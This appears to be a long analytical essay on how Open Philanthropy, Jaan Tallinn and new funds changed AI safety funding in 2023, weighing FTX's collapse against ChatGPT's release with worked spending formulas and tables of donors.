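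Another commenter, Aleks_K, replied that people would treat the tiers as a ranking of organisations, although Open Philanthropy had ranked only particular grants. Readers would also lack much of the information behind each judgement. Someone else suggested that the hurried rankings might be off by a tier in either direction, making it hard to tell a grant just above the bar from one just below it.

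The heads of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their organisations' tiers, even if the tiers were poor. Linch, another commenter, agreed on behalf of any organisation he might found, "but only if the tier is pretty good." He may have been joking, but a voluntary list would probably contain too many good results, because organisations with poor tiers could decline to be included. Belfield added that contacting more than 100 grantees, some of whom would dispute their rankings, could take a lot of senior staff time.

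Karnofsky wrote in his post that he could give little public detail, because Open Philanthropy defined the bar by comparison with specific grants its staff knew well. A list with the names removed would have answered some of the worries about reputation. It would also have let outsiders calculate how AI grants had fared, which they cannot do from the three percentages.

### How much Open Philanthropy could afford to spend

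The ranking could not settle how far down the list to go. For that, Karnofsky and his colleagues estimated how much they could spend each year if they wanted their longtermist capital to last between 20 and 50 years. Suppose a funder earns a return r after inflation and spends the same real amount at the end of every year. The share of its initial capital that it can spend each year, if the money is to run out after n years, is

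s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

With r = 0.05, s is about 8.0% for 20 years and about 5.5% for 50, matching Karnofsky's figures. A funder with $100 that spends $8 a year earns $5 in the first year and finishes it with $97. In the second year it earns $4.85, so its capital falls a little faster and runs out after about 20 years. If it spends $5.50 a year, it still has $99.50 after the first year. Spending a little under 5% would never exhaust the capital.

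Karnofsky considered the difference between the 20-year and 50-year budgets "not huge", although annual spending is almost 1.5 times as high under the 20-year plan. The share of funding that went to longtermist work made a larger difference. He assumed it would be between 30% and 50% of Open Philanthropy's total, and a 50% share gives a budget two-thirds larger than a 30% share.

He wrote that with the bar he chose, spending could roughly double before reaching a rate that would use up the capital in about 20 years. This implies Open Philanthropy planned to start by spending around 4% of its capital a year. That is below the assumed 5% return, so at that rate the capital would have grown. He expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the capital for a few years, and wanted to be able to pay for them without raising the bar again.

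In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate every grant's value per dollar and fund any that beat the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had tried such calculations but did not trust the results enough to override his more informal judgements. When Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before, Karnofsky had no good answer. Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for global health, but it has no comparable figure for AI safety.

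Setting the bar by budget also limits how ChatGPT could have affected it. A lower estimate of the available capital raises the bar, as does a longer queue of good projects. Greater worry about AI has no effect unless the funder ranks AI grants higher, gives longtermist work a larger share of the money or decides to spend it sooner. In his January post, which does not mention ChatGPT, Karnofsky attributes the higher bar to the decline in other funding and the growth of the longtermist and AI alignment communities, reasons much like those he gave before ChatGPT existed.

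In a comment on the post, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea thought Open Philanthropy should be spending sooner. Many forecasters had moved up their estimates of when AI would transform the world, and he asked whether Open Philanthropy should consider spending at least its AI money within five to ten years. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, thought it made no sense to fund 50 years of alignment research if human-level AI was 20 years away.

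Karnofsky replied on 21 March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4. He wrote that even if transformative AI would probably arrive in well under 20 years, Open Philanthropy might want a reserve for a "crunch time" shortly before it, when it would be clearer what needed doing. A 10–25% chance that AI would take longer was also some reason not to spend everything early. Faster spending could still be justified if there were enough good projects below the current bar, but he had looked through the ranking and did not think there were.

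In his reply, he concedes much of the objection, since he makes the pace depend on the quality of today's projects rather than on a fixed schedule. Still, he had led the exercise, and almost four months after ChatGPT's release he was defending the same bar, whether or not he had come to think AI was much closer because of ChatGPT.

### How a higher bar can go with more spending

Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years, despite the higher bar. This is possible if more projects seek its funding. Suppose, with invented figures, that Open Philanthropy spent $100 last year and the Future Fund spent $75. Open Philanthropy then raises its bar so that only $55 of its own earlier grants would qualify. The Future Fund closes, and $35 worth of its projects clear the new bar. Growth in the field adds another $20 worth, bringing the total to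 $110.

| Open Philanthropy's spending | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier kinds of grant, above the new bar | $55 | $55 |
| Its earlier kinds of grant, below the new bar | $45 | $0 |
| Former Future Fund projects above the new bar | $0 | $35 |
| New projects above the new bar | $0 | $20 |
| Total | $100 | $110 |

Open Philanthropy spends 10% more, although it has stopped making almost half of the grants it made before. If it had kept the old bar, and all the Future Fund's projects had cleared it, Open Philanthropy would have had to spend at least $195. The two funders together spent $175 last year and Open Philanthropy alone spends $110 this year, so the field has lost more than a third of its money. A rise in Open Philanthropy's grants therefore doesn't prove that AI safety had more money.

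Growth in the field could eventually have the same effect without any projects from the Future Fund. Berger estimates that the opportunities above the bar had been increasing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate, the $55 in the example would become about $83 after one year and $124 after two. By 2024, Open Philanthropy could have spent more than before the collapse with the bar unchanged. Some of that growth may have come from interest in ChatGPT, but the trend was several years old.

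Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks changed little in 2023, and the bar may not have been the only constraint. Berger writes that the number of staff making these grants doubled between 2019 and 2022 while the grants grew far faster, and that Open Philanthropy had too few people to pursue all the opportunities that interest in AI had created. Some projects may have gone unfunded in 2023 because nobody had time to evaluate them.

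## What reasons did Open Philanthropy give for favouring catastrophic risks?

Through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's giving had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to catastrophic risks. In March 2024, Berger gave three reasons for moving the next dollar towards catastrophic risks: Open Philanthropy had fewer assets, the Future Fund had closed, and AI had become much more prominent, which is the only one of the three directly related to ChatGPT.

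Open Philanthropy's staff made this case in a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz, whose money it was. The staff aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if they could find enough grants that met the higher bar.

### Why a smaller fortune hurt global health more

Berger thinks most of Open Philanthropy's global health grants are similarly cost-effective, so they lie close to the bar for funding. Catastrophic-risk grants vary more: some are far above the bar and others far below. When the bar rises a little, many global health grants fail it, while most catastrophic-risk grants still pass.

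Suppose, with invented figures, that Open Philanthropy makes $100 of grants in each area and then raises its bar for both. If $60 of the global health grants but only $10 of the catastrophic-risk grants are below the new bar, spending falls to $40 in global health and $90 in catastrophic risks. This shift doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the importance of either area.

Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, had already used this argument to explain why Open Philanthropy was cutting its support for GiveWell's charities from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. GiveWell expected $421 million from other donors in 2024, enough to pay for many of its best grants, so Open Philanthropy's money would go to grants closer to GiveWell's minimum bar for cost-effectiveness. Programmes that hand out malaria drugs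 or vitamins can also grow more than research and advocacy can before they become much less cost-effective.

However, Berger and Oehlsen were comparing GiveWell's charities with Open Philanthropy's other global health grants, not with its catastrophic-risk grants. The cut also had causes unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy's newer global health programmes had found better uses for some of the money. About 75% of its planned 2024 spending on its own global health programmes came from budgets it had already promised to their staff, so GiveWell's share may have been easier to cut.

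Berger gives no data showing that catastrophic-risk grants are less sensitive to the bar. In Karnofsky's ranking exercise, about 45% of the money in past longtermist grants fell below the new bar, which is a lot if most of those grants were far from the old bar. Berger could still be right if the bar rose steeply, but Karnofsky could not say how far it had risen.

### The Future Fund and logarithmic returns

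The argument from the Future Fund's closure depends on how much good each extra dollar does as a field receives more money. If funders choose the best projects first, each dollar achieves less than the one before. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes by default that the total good done grows with the logarithm of funding. Let F be all the money a field receives, and let k stand for how much good the field offers. Then the total value V and the value of the next dollar V′ are

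V(F) = k ln F and V′(F) = k/F.

The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to funding. If funding falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, so Berger concluded that the next dollar spent on those risks had become more than twice as cost-effective.

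An invented example shows how this would change a funder's decisions. A funder has $100 to divide between global health and catastrophic risks. Another funder gives $40 to catastrophic risks, nobody else gives to global health, and k is the same for both areas. The first funder does the most good when the next dollar is equally valuable in each area, which here means both areas receive the same total.

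| | Global health | Catastrophic risks, from this funder | Catastrophic risks, from the other funder | Catastrophic risks, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the other funder closes | $70 | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| Just after it closes | $70 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| After the first funder adjusts | $50 | $50 | $0 | $50 |

Just after the closure, the next dollar for catastrophic risks is worth 70/30, or about 2.3 times, what it was before. The first funder responds by moving $20 from global health to catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks still end up with $20 less than at the start, and the next dollar in either area is now worth 1.4 times what it was at the start, so the funder should set a higher standard for grants in both.

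One funder's closure can thus explain a higher bar, more spending on catastrophic risks and less on global health, even if ChatGPT had no effect. The example starts from Open Philanthropy's 70–30 split, but the equal values of k are arbitrary, so the 50–50 result is not an estimate of what Open Philanthropy should have done.

Applying the logarithmic rule to AI safety is a guess. Berger and Oehlsen call the rule a "prior" (a starting assumption) for research and advocacy, and neither they nor Berger writing alone offer evidence that AI safety grants follow it. A more general rule makes the next dollar's value proportional to 1/F^η, where F is funding and η sets how quickly returns diminish. The logarithmic rule is the case where η = 1. If funding halves, the next dollar becomes 1.4 times as valuable with η = 0.5, twice as valuable with η = 1 and four times as valuable with η = 2. Losing a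 big funder makes the next dollar more valuable in every case, but Berger's "more than two" depends on the logarithmic assumption.

F also stands for funding expected over many years, most of which never existed. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy learned that the catastrophic risks field had all along had less money than it had assumed. Part of its move towards catastrophic risks therefore corrected a forecasting error, which it would have needed to correct even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

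### Why AI was a "more complicated consideration"

Berger calls the new prominence of AI "a more complicated consideration" than the other two. He judges it by Open Philanthropy's criteria for choosing causes: how neglected a problem is, how tractable it is (whether money can do much about it), and how important it is.

ChatGPT made the dangers of AI less neglected in one sense, because newspapers and politicians now discussed them. Berger replies that few other philanthropists were paying to reduce them, so Open Philanthropy was "as eager as ever" to do so. This is a reason for Open Philanthropy to maintain its giving, but not to increase it. If ChatGPT had brought in many large donors, F would have risen and the next dollar would have been worth less, which could have weakened the case for Open Philanthropy to give more.

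On tractability, Berger points to legislation, high-level international meetings and the new AI Safety Institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. This is his clearest case that public interest in AI increased what a grant could achieve, since an idea for regulation is more useful when a government is looking for one.

Much of this evidence came too late to explain the cut to GiveWell, though. The British summit took place in November 2023, a month after Berger and Oehlsen announced the cut, and GiveWell had already expected the cut in April. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) cites GiveWell's median prediction from that month that Open Philanthropy would give it $102 million in 2024, almost exactly the amount it was later promised. The political changes of late 2023 could still have influenced the plan to double catastrophic-risk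 spending, which Berger described in March 2024.

On importance, Berger cites his own higher estimate of how much AI would transform the world. He says Open Philanthropy as a whole was surprised by the level of public interest but not by the underlying technology. If so, ChatGPT changed Open Philanthropy's view of what was politically possible more than its view of where AI was heading, since its staff already expected powerful AI.

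### When did the review begin?

Berger gives two dates for the start of the review. In May 2023, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had decided "in the fall of 2022" to revisit the split between the two areas. In March 2024, he wrote that it had started an internal process "at the end of 2022". Both can be true if Open Philanthropy decided some weeks before it began the work.

The difference matters because FTX failed and OpenAI released ChatGPT late that autumn. If Open Philanthropy decided on the review in September or October, neither event prompted it. If it decided in mid-November, FTX's failure might have. ChatGPT could have prompted the review only if the decision came in December, and even then the fall in assets would be enough to explain it. However, the review continued into 2023, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 could still have affected its conclusions.

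Moskovitz gave his own reasons while the review was under way. On 25 February 2023, a commenter on Karnofsky's *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (2023) asked whether longtermist giving might fall with Berger in charge. Moskovitz replied that he expected it to rise. He thought Open Philanthropy was spending too little on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) because the Future Fund had collapsed and because, over "the past ~5 years", he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. He added that Open Philanthropy had not spent its full theoretical budget in 2022.

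This comment is better evidence than a review published a year later, since Moskovitz was one of the four people who made the decision and much of the money was his. ChatGPT had been out for less than three months and may have contributed to the last part of his five-year change of mind, but he did not mention it. Before GPT-4 came out, he already expected more spending on catastrophic risks.

The reasons varied from one statement to the next:

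| Date | Who | Reasons for giving catastrophic risks more, or for reconsidering the split |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Moskovitz | The Future Fund's end; a gradual change in when he expected advanced AI |
| May 2023 | Berger | Longtermist fields could now use more money; fewer assets |
| October 2023 | Berger and Oehlsen | Fewer assets; more good opportunities in catastrophic risks; "events in the world" |
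| March 2024 | Berger | Fewer assets; the Future Fund's end; the prominence of AI |

"Events in the world" could mean FTX, ChatGPT or both. Berger may have said less in 2023 because the review was unfinished, or he may have come to see AI as a reason only during the review. He may also have connected the decision with the largest events of the period more easily in hindsight. People often explain a decision more tidily after making it, and the March 2024 list leaves out the growth in good projects, which both earlier staff statements included. However, Berger discusses that growth elsewhere in the same review.

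These statements don't show how much each reason counted. Berger gives a number only for the loss of the Future Fund, which was the easiest reason to put into a formula but not necessarily the most important. Each of the three reasons might have been enough on its own. In that case, Open Philanthropy would have moved money towards catastrophic risks even without ChatGPT, which might have affected only the amount.

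### Karnofsky's departure

Karnofsky went on leave on 8 March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, starting with standards that would stop companies from building or releasing systems that were too dangerous. He wrote that he was very concerned transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50%.

Karnofsky had been planning to hand over Open Philanthropy since before ChatGPT's release, although the timing suggests a reaction to it. He, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had discussed a handover since 2018 and had prepared for this step for more than a year. When a reader asked whether he now expected AI sooner, he said that the move was partly about that, partly about the opportunities he saw and partly about Open Philanthropy's stage of development.

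Karnofsky never returned as chief executive. He became Director of AI Strategy when Berger took sole charge in July 2023. By October he no longer approved grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he explained that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially as he was married to the president of Anthropic, a major AI company.

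Open Philanthropy also changed chief executives in 2023, which may have altered the effect of the new AI models on it. Berger, who had previously run the global health side, says that AI's progress changed his mind, whereas Karnofsky was already worried enough about AI to leave his job over it. The same news might have influenced Open Philanthropy less if Karnofsky had still been in charge.

### Too few people to make the grants

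Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants had not grown much by the end of 2023, whatever its leaders had decided about the split. Berger says the expansion that year was more in staff than in money. Open Philanthropy had few people who could assess AI grants, especially in technical research.

In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) describes how this came about. The three people who had run the technical programme all left for other jobs in 2021, including Beckstead, who went on to run the Future Fund. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and a colleague, Asya Bergal, handled the smaller ones, until both moved to other work. Cotra, who had been a researcher, began making grants in October 2022. FTX collapsed a few weeks later, and she spent all her time on applications from its former grantees until late January. So during ChatGPT's first two months, the only person at Open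 Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants was busy with the consequences of FTX's collapse.

Skoglund and Jona report that in September 2023 Cotra said all of Open Philanthropy's AI teams were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant. Her own team gained its second member in October, while the AI governance team had five people and the team that trains and recruits people had eight. Cotra had not had time to open a general application form or get to know academics who might work on safety. She thought that with more staff her team could easily double its grants, which had been about $25 million in 2022.

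Open Philanthropy announced a hiring round on 29 September 2023 that eventually included more than 20 positions across its catastrophic-risk teams. It said that these teams had turned down potentially promising projects because they lacked time to investigate them. It also said that its grantmaking mattered more because available capital had fallen and because there was a "global boom of interest in AI risk". It wrote that there were now "more opportunities in a space with less total funding".

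Open Philanthropy needed more staff before FTX collapsed and before ChatGPT's release added to its backlog. During the question-and-answer session, Luke Muehlhauser, who led the governance team, said he should have started expanding it by 2021 at the latest. He had hesitated because the team's strategy kept changing and he did not want to hire people for jobs that might disappear. By 2022 he had so much work that he had to hire anyway. On the technical side, Open Philanthropy struggled to find qualified people who wanted to make grants instead of doing research themselves.

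The shortage also makes the logarithmic argument a weaker guide to what would happen in 2023. The next dollar may be worth twice as much in principle, but it achieves little if nobody has time to decide where to send it. A funder in that position hires before it spends more, so a decision to favour catastrophic risks would show up in job advertisements before grant totals. Low growth in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that neither ChatGPT nor the loss of the Future Fund had changed Open Philanthropy's priorities.

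A reader of the March 2024 review complained that even doubled spending on AI would be under 2% of the available fortune each year. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the main obstacle was still a lack of staff. A year later, Berger (2025) admitted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that spending on technical safety had been "too slow". He again blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, but added that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants and had not recognised quickly enough that better models were making such research more valuable.

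That disappointment, which his 2024 explanation doesn't mention, counts against the idea that ChatGPT quickly persuaded Open Philanthropy to pay for more technical research. The larger increases came later. In *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected in November 2025 that catastrophic-risk grants for the year would exceed $500 million, over 60% more than in 2024.

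## Which donors arrived in 2023, and what prompted them?

Several new AI safety funds opened in 2023, but most of their known funding came from people who already gave to the field. The largest known increase came from Jaan Tallinn, whose donations almost doubled. Governments and AI companies also promised money, probably because of the new models. Many of the private donors whom ChatGPT seems to have attracted were not expected to give until 2024.

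The best evidence of a donor's motive is the date they first planned the fund. A fund designed in October 2022 can't be a response to FTX's collapse or ChatGPT, even if the donor announced it the following summer. For most of these funds that date is unknown, so the remaining evidence is the donor's stated reason and the purpose of the money. This evidence is weaker because the same fund could support grantees who lost FTX funding and give donors alarmed by GPT-4 a place to donate.

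| Source of money | Conceived | Announced | Amount | Stated reason | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear's emergency funding | November 2022 | November 2022 | Under $10,000 per person | Help Future Fund grantees | FTX |
| Manifund's regranting | May 2023 | July 2023 | About $2 million | Slow grants after FTX; donor liked the Future Fund's method | Mixed |
| Lightspeed Grants | Reportedly 2022 | 7 June 2023 | $5 million, later $9.6 million | Slow grantmaking; growing interest in AI risk | Mixed, probably an older plan |
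| Jaan Tallinn | Pledge made in 2020 | Yearly | $44 million in 2023, up from $23 million | A five-year pledge; none for the increase | Older plan for the minimum, unknown for the rest |
| Foresight Institute's AI fund | Unknown | 2023 | $1–1.2 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nonlinear Network | Unknown | 2023 | Unknown | One application for many funders | Unknown |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Unknown | 2023 | About $30 million over three years | Fill urgent gaps | Unknown |
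| Longview Philanthropy's new donors | 2023 | Expected in 2024 | $20–100 million | Growing interest in AI safety | Capability releases |
| US National Science Foundation | Unknown | By May 2023 | $20 million over two years | Make machine learning safe in high-stakes uses | Probably an older plan |
| British government's taskforce | Unknown | 24 April 2023 | £100 million | AI risk, regulation and international coordination | Capability releases |
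| Frontier Model Forum | Unknown | 25 October 2023 | $10 million | Better tests of AI models | Capability releases |
| OpenAI's grants | Unknown | 14 December 2023 | $10 million | Technical safety research | Capability releases |

### Help for the Future Fund's grantees

Nonlinear, a group that runs projects to reduce the risk from AI, made the clearest response to FTX's collapse and one of the smallest. In November 2022 it offered quick "bridge funding" to Future Fund grantees for whom less than $10,000 would be a substantial help. Even a hundred such grants would have cost less than $1 million. Nonlinear took the idea from Fast Grants, which had funded research during the Covid pandemic. The offer was for people FTX had left without money, so ChatGPT did not prompt it.

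Nonlinear also set up the Nonlinear Network, through which people could apply to several funders at once. Skoglund and Jona could not find out how much money it had committed, or whether it was still active in October 2023. The network would have been equally useful to applicants who had lost FTX grants and to new donors looking for projects, so its design does not indicate what prompted it.

The origin of Manifund's regranting programme is much better documented. Manifund, the charitable arm of the forecasting website Manifold Markets, started in January 2023 to test a different idea, letting investors buy shares in charitable projects that might later win prizes. In May somebody introduced its staff to an anonymous donor, whom they call D. According to Manifund's review of 2023, D liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to spend $1.5 million on regrantors of his or her own. The staff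 were between projects and already had a website that could handle the grants. They had also found that other funders had become very slow to answer applicants since FTX's collapse, and thought they could help.

D chose five regrantors and gave them budgets of up to about $400,000 each. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Future Fund's team. Manifund's staff then added 11 regrantors with budgets of about $50,000 each, funded mainly by a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant.

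FTX therefore explains the programme's form and part of the staff's motive. It doesn't explain why D wanted to give $1.5 million two months after GPT-4 came out. D may have wanted to replace some of what the Future Fund had done, or may have become worried about AI that spring and liked the Future Fund's method.

Manifund said in its launch announcement that it had about $2 million to give, while the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million. The Future Fund's AI regrants, which totalled $11 million by June 2022, are a fairer comparison. Manifund sent at most $1.7 million to technical AI safety and AI governance in 2023, about 15% as much. Its regranting programme, modelled on the Future Fund's, had given $5.1 million to all causes by mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. That is less than half of what the Future Fund's regrantors gave to AI alone in under four months.

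### Lightspeed Grants

Lightspeed Grants, run by Oliver Habryka's organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, reportedly dates from 2022 but didn't accept applications until the summer of 2023. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) announced on 7 June that the fund had $5 million to give, mostly from Tallinn.

If the earlier date is right, FTX's collapse could have prompted Lightspeed only if the idea arose in the last seven weeks of 2022, and ChatGPT could have prompted it only if the idea arose in December. Habryka also gave reasons that could have built up over many years. He had been making grants for more than five years, and he thought application forms were too complicated and answers took too long. Donors also played what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would fund a project first. FTX's collapse probably made the delays worse,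 as Manifund's staff found, but Habryka did not mention it, even though Lightcone had been an FTX grantee.

He did expect the "recent uptick in interest" in AI's dangers to produce many new donors, who would need help finding projects. A commenter agreed, and guessed that a central fundraising effort could raise at least $10 million now that the public took the subject more seriously. Habryka replied that he was planning to approach more funders now that Lightspeed had launched, so in June 2023 most of the expected donors had yet to appear. The prospect of new donors was a good reason to build a service for them, but it doesn't explain Tallinn's $5 million.

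When another reader was confused about how Lightspeed differed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Habryka answered that it was "a kind of spinoff", partly meant to create competition between ways of distributing money for Tallinn and other donors. Lightspeed therefore looks more like a reorganisation of Tallinn's giving than a reaction to any event, though ChatGPT may still have affected when it opened and how Habryka presented it. Anyone who dated the fund by its launch would count all of its money as arriving after ChatGPT, and might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT was the cause.

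### Tallinn and the price of Ether

Tallinn was concerned about AI long before ChatGPT. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) called him the technology investor who had arguably done the most to address the threat. In the same year, he committed to a minimum level of giving for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*. For each year covered below, he set the minimum at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of Ether, the Ethereum network's cryptocurrency. He compared the minimum with his actual giving in yearly reports, including *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* and its successors for 2022 and 2024.

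| Year | Lowest price of Ether | Minimum under the pledge | Amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $994 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42.0 million | $51 million |

Tallinn's pledge explains almost none of the increase in his giving in 2023. He had given $23 million in 2022 and could have met the 2023 minimum by adding $0.8 million, but he added $21 million. In 2024 the minimum rose by $18 million, so the pledge required him to give almost as much as he had in 2023, regardless of his interest in AI.

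Cryptocurrency could also have affected Tallinn's giving by making him richer. He held most of his wealth in Bitcoin and Ether in 2020, according to Coinspeaker's *Skype Co-founder Donates Bitcoin and Ethereum to UK AI Firm* (2020), which relays a Fortune interview. Ether never fell below $2,100 in 2024, so by the start of that year it must have risen at least 76% from its 2023 low. If Tallinn still held a large amount of it, he could have afforded to give more in 2023 even if his views hadn't changed.

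But wealth isn't a complete explanation either. Ether traded above $4,000 in late 2021, well above any price it reached in 2023, yet Tallinn gave only half as much in 2021 as in 2023. The increase also began early in 2023. In *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, published on 30 April, Austin (2023) reported on the results of that fund's first round. According to Skoglund and Jona, that round alone exceeded the fund's total for 2022.

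Tallinn also owned shares in AI companies. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including Anthropic. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. If the AI boom raised the value of those shares, it may have made him wealthier as well as more worried, although shares in a private company are hard to sell.

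He gave no reason for the increase. In July 2023 he revised his priorities, seemingly in favour of AI governance, and when he published his figures for the year he wrote that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race". He may have been reacting to GPT-4, or he may have feared such a race for years and now seen more that he could do about it.

FTX's collapse could have led donors who give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give more without changing their views. The fund's advisers read the applications and recommend amounts, and the donors can then adjust their budgets. If the Future Fund's former grantees applied, the advisers probably saw more good projects and recommended more money. ChatGPT may also have increased the number of good applications, so this doesn't settle which event mattered more.

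Tallinn was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only donor in the second half of 2022, according to its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022). The *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) adds the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and other threats to humanity. Before joining that round, the institute was already offering fellowships to doctoral students in AI safety, with a deadline four days after FTX's bankruptcy. Its money came largely from a donation of cryptocurrency nominally worth about $600 million, so cryptocurrency prices affected it too.

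### Governments and companies

The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on AI safety in 2023 and another $10 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the total. The first deadline for proposals was 26 May 2023. A public agency normally needs many months to design a programme, find the money and bring in an outside partner, so work on this programme probably began before November 2022.

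The call's content also suggests that it was planned before ChatGPT's release. The foundation asked for research on machine-learning systems that meet unfamiliar conditions in high-stakes settings, and for ways to detect faults that ordinary tests miss. Researchers had been working on those problems for years, and if ChatGPT had prompted the call, the foundation would probably have written more about chatbots. This is an inference from the call's subject and timetable, since it is unknown when the foundation started planning.

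Governments were already funding related work before ChatGPT. In 2022, UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI. The programme's priorities included "responsible and trustworthy" AI and uses of AI in health, farming and defence. Only a small part of that money would count as AI safety funding on a strict definition, but it shows that a government grant announced after November 2022 need not be a reaction to that month's events.

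The motive for the British government's £100 million taskforce is easier to identify. Ministers announced it 41 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it was set up to work on "foundation models", large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They had no obvious reason to replace the FTX Foundation's grants. The sum was far larger than any of the new private funds, but it paid for a government body, and it was unclear how many years it had to last. Researchers who had lost Future Fund grants could apply for jobs there, but could not expect the taskforce to pay for their existing projects.

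The two company programmes came late in the year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its $10 million fund a week before the British AI Safety Summit. The money was mainly for better ways to test models and for red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. The companies may have wanted something to show at the summit, but the summit itself resulted from governments' new interest in AI.

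OpenAI's $10 million was for outside researchers, including graduate students and people working alone. One topic was whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, a question that becomes urgent only if models keep improving. OpenAI already had its own safety staff and knew more than the public about what was coming, so progress inside the company may have prompted the grants more than ChatGPT's popularity did. OpenAI announced the grants on 14 December, so they could hardly have paid for any research in 2023.

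### New donors who had mostly not given yet

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on their donations, so its staff were well placed to notice new donors. They told Skoglund and Jona that interest in AI safety had grown and that they expected larger donations to follow. They very roughly estimated that individuals and foundations they knew of, including some they did not advise, would give an additional $20–100 million in 2024. This is the best evidence that the new models were attracting private donors, although it is a forecast with a wide range, and Longview had an incentive to be optimistic.

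Skoglund and Jona also point out that people newly interested in AI safety may take a year or so to decide to give a substantial amount. A donor who first worried about AI when GPT-4 came out might therefore not appear in the records until 2024. The Future Fund's grants, however, stopped immediately. Comparing 2022 with 2023 would then capture the full loss from FTX but only part of any gain from ChatGPT.

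The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund might be an early example of such a gain. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to pool money from several donors and spend it quickly on urgent needs. It raised about $30 million over its first three years, making it larger than Manifund's programme and Foresight's fund combined. Its donors' motives are unknown, and an urgent need could be a project that FTX had abandoned or a sudden chance to influence a new law.

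Even less is known about the Foresight Institute's fund. Skoglund and Jona list it among the grantmakers that started in 2023 and put its size at $1–1.2 million, but it is not known when or why the fund was conceived.

### How much of the money was additional?

Skoglund and Jona warned that they could not tell how much of the new funds' money was additional, meaning money the field would not have received otherwise. Among the new funds that gave mainly to AI safety or other long-term causes, they knew the size of three, which totaled about $8 million: Lightspeed had $5 million, Manifund $2 million and Foresight just over $1 million. Tallinn was already the main donor behind Lightspeed.

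Some of Manifund's money also came from existing funders. By September 2023 it had raised about $2.4 million, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023). D had given $1.5 million of that, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $0.4 million, and the Future Fund $0.5 million. If D and Foresight's donors were all new to the field, they brought in at most $2.7 million, about a third of what the three funds seemed to offer.

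The new funds also asked the old ones, and each other, for money. Manifund requested $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Austin Chen applied to Lightspeed for another $500,000, and wondered in the application whether he should go directly to Tallinn instead. If Lightspeed had agreed, a list of funds would have counted Tallinn's $500,000 twice. Manifund attracted about 40 individual donors who had no previous connection to its staff, but together they gave only $95,000.

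Under Lightspeed's method of dividing money, a new donor could add to the total even by supporting projects that already had backers. Each evaluator first spends a budget as if nobody else were giving. If four evaluators each offer the same $1,000 to an organisation, it receives $1,000 in all, and each evaluator gets $750 back to spend on the next project on their list. The process repeats until almost nothing is left to return. A new donor's money therefore frees other donors' money for projects that would have missed out, unless those donors cut their budgets in response. They could do that because Habryka let donors change their totals after seeing the evaluations, or withdraw completely.

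The same man was the main donor to both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF set its amounts for the second half of 2023 after Lightspeed had set its own, and aimed for a combined total. That total was $21.29 million, including $9.62 million through Lightspeed, according to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a website that lists grants. The *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* had estimated between $9 million and $21 million. Lightspeed added about $0.3 million if the round would have reached the top of that range anyway, or about $6.3 million if it would have ended in the middle, at $15 million.

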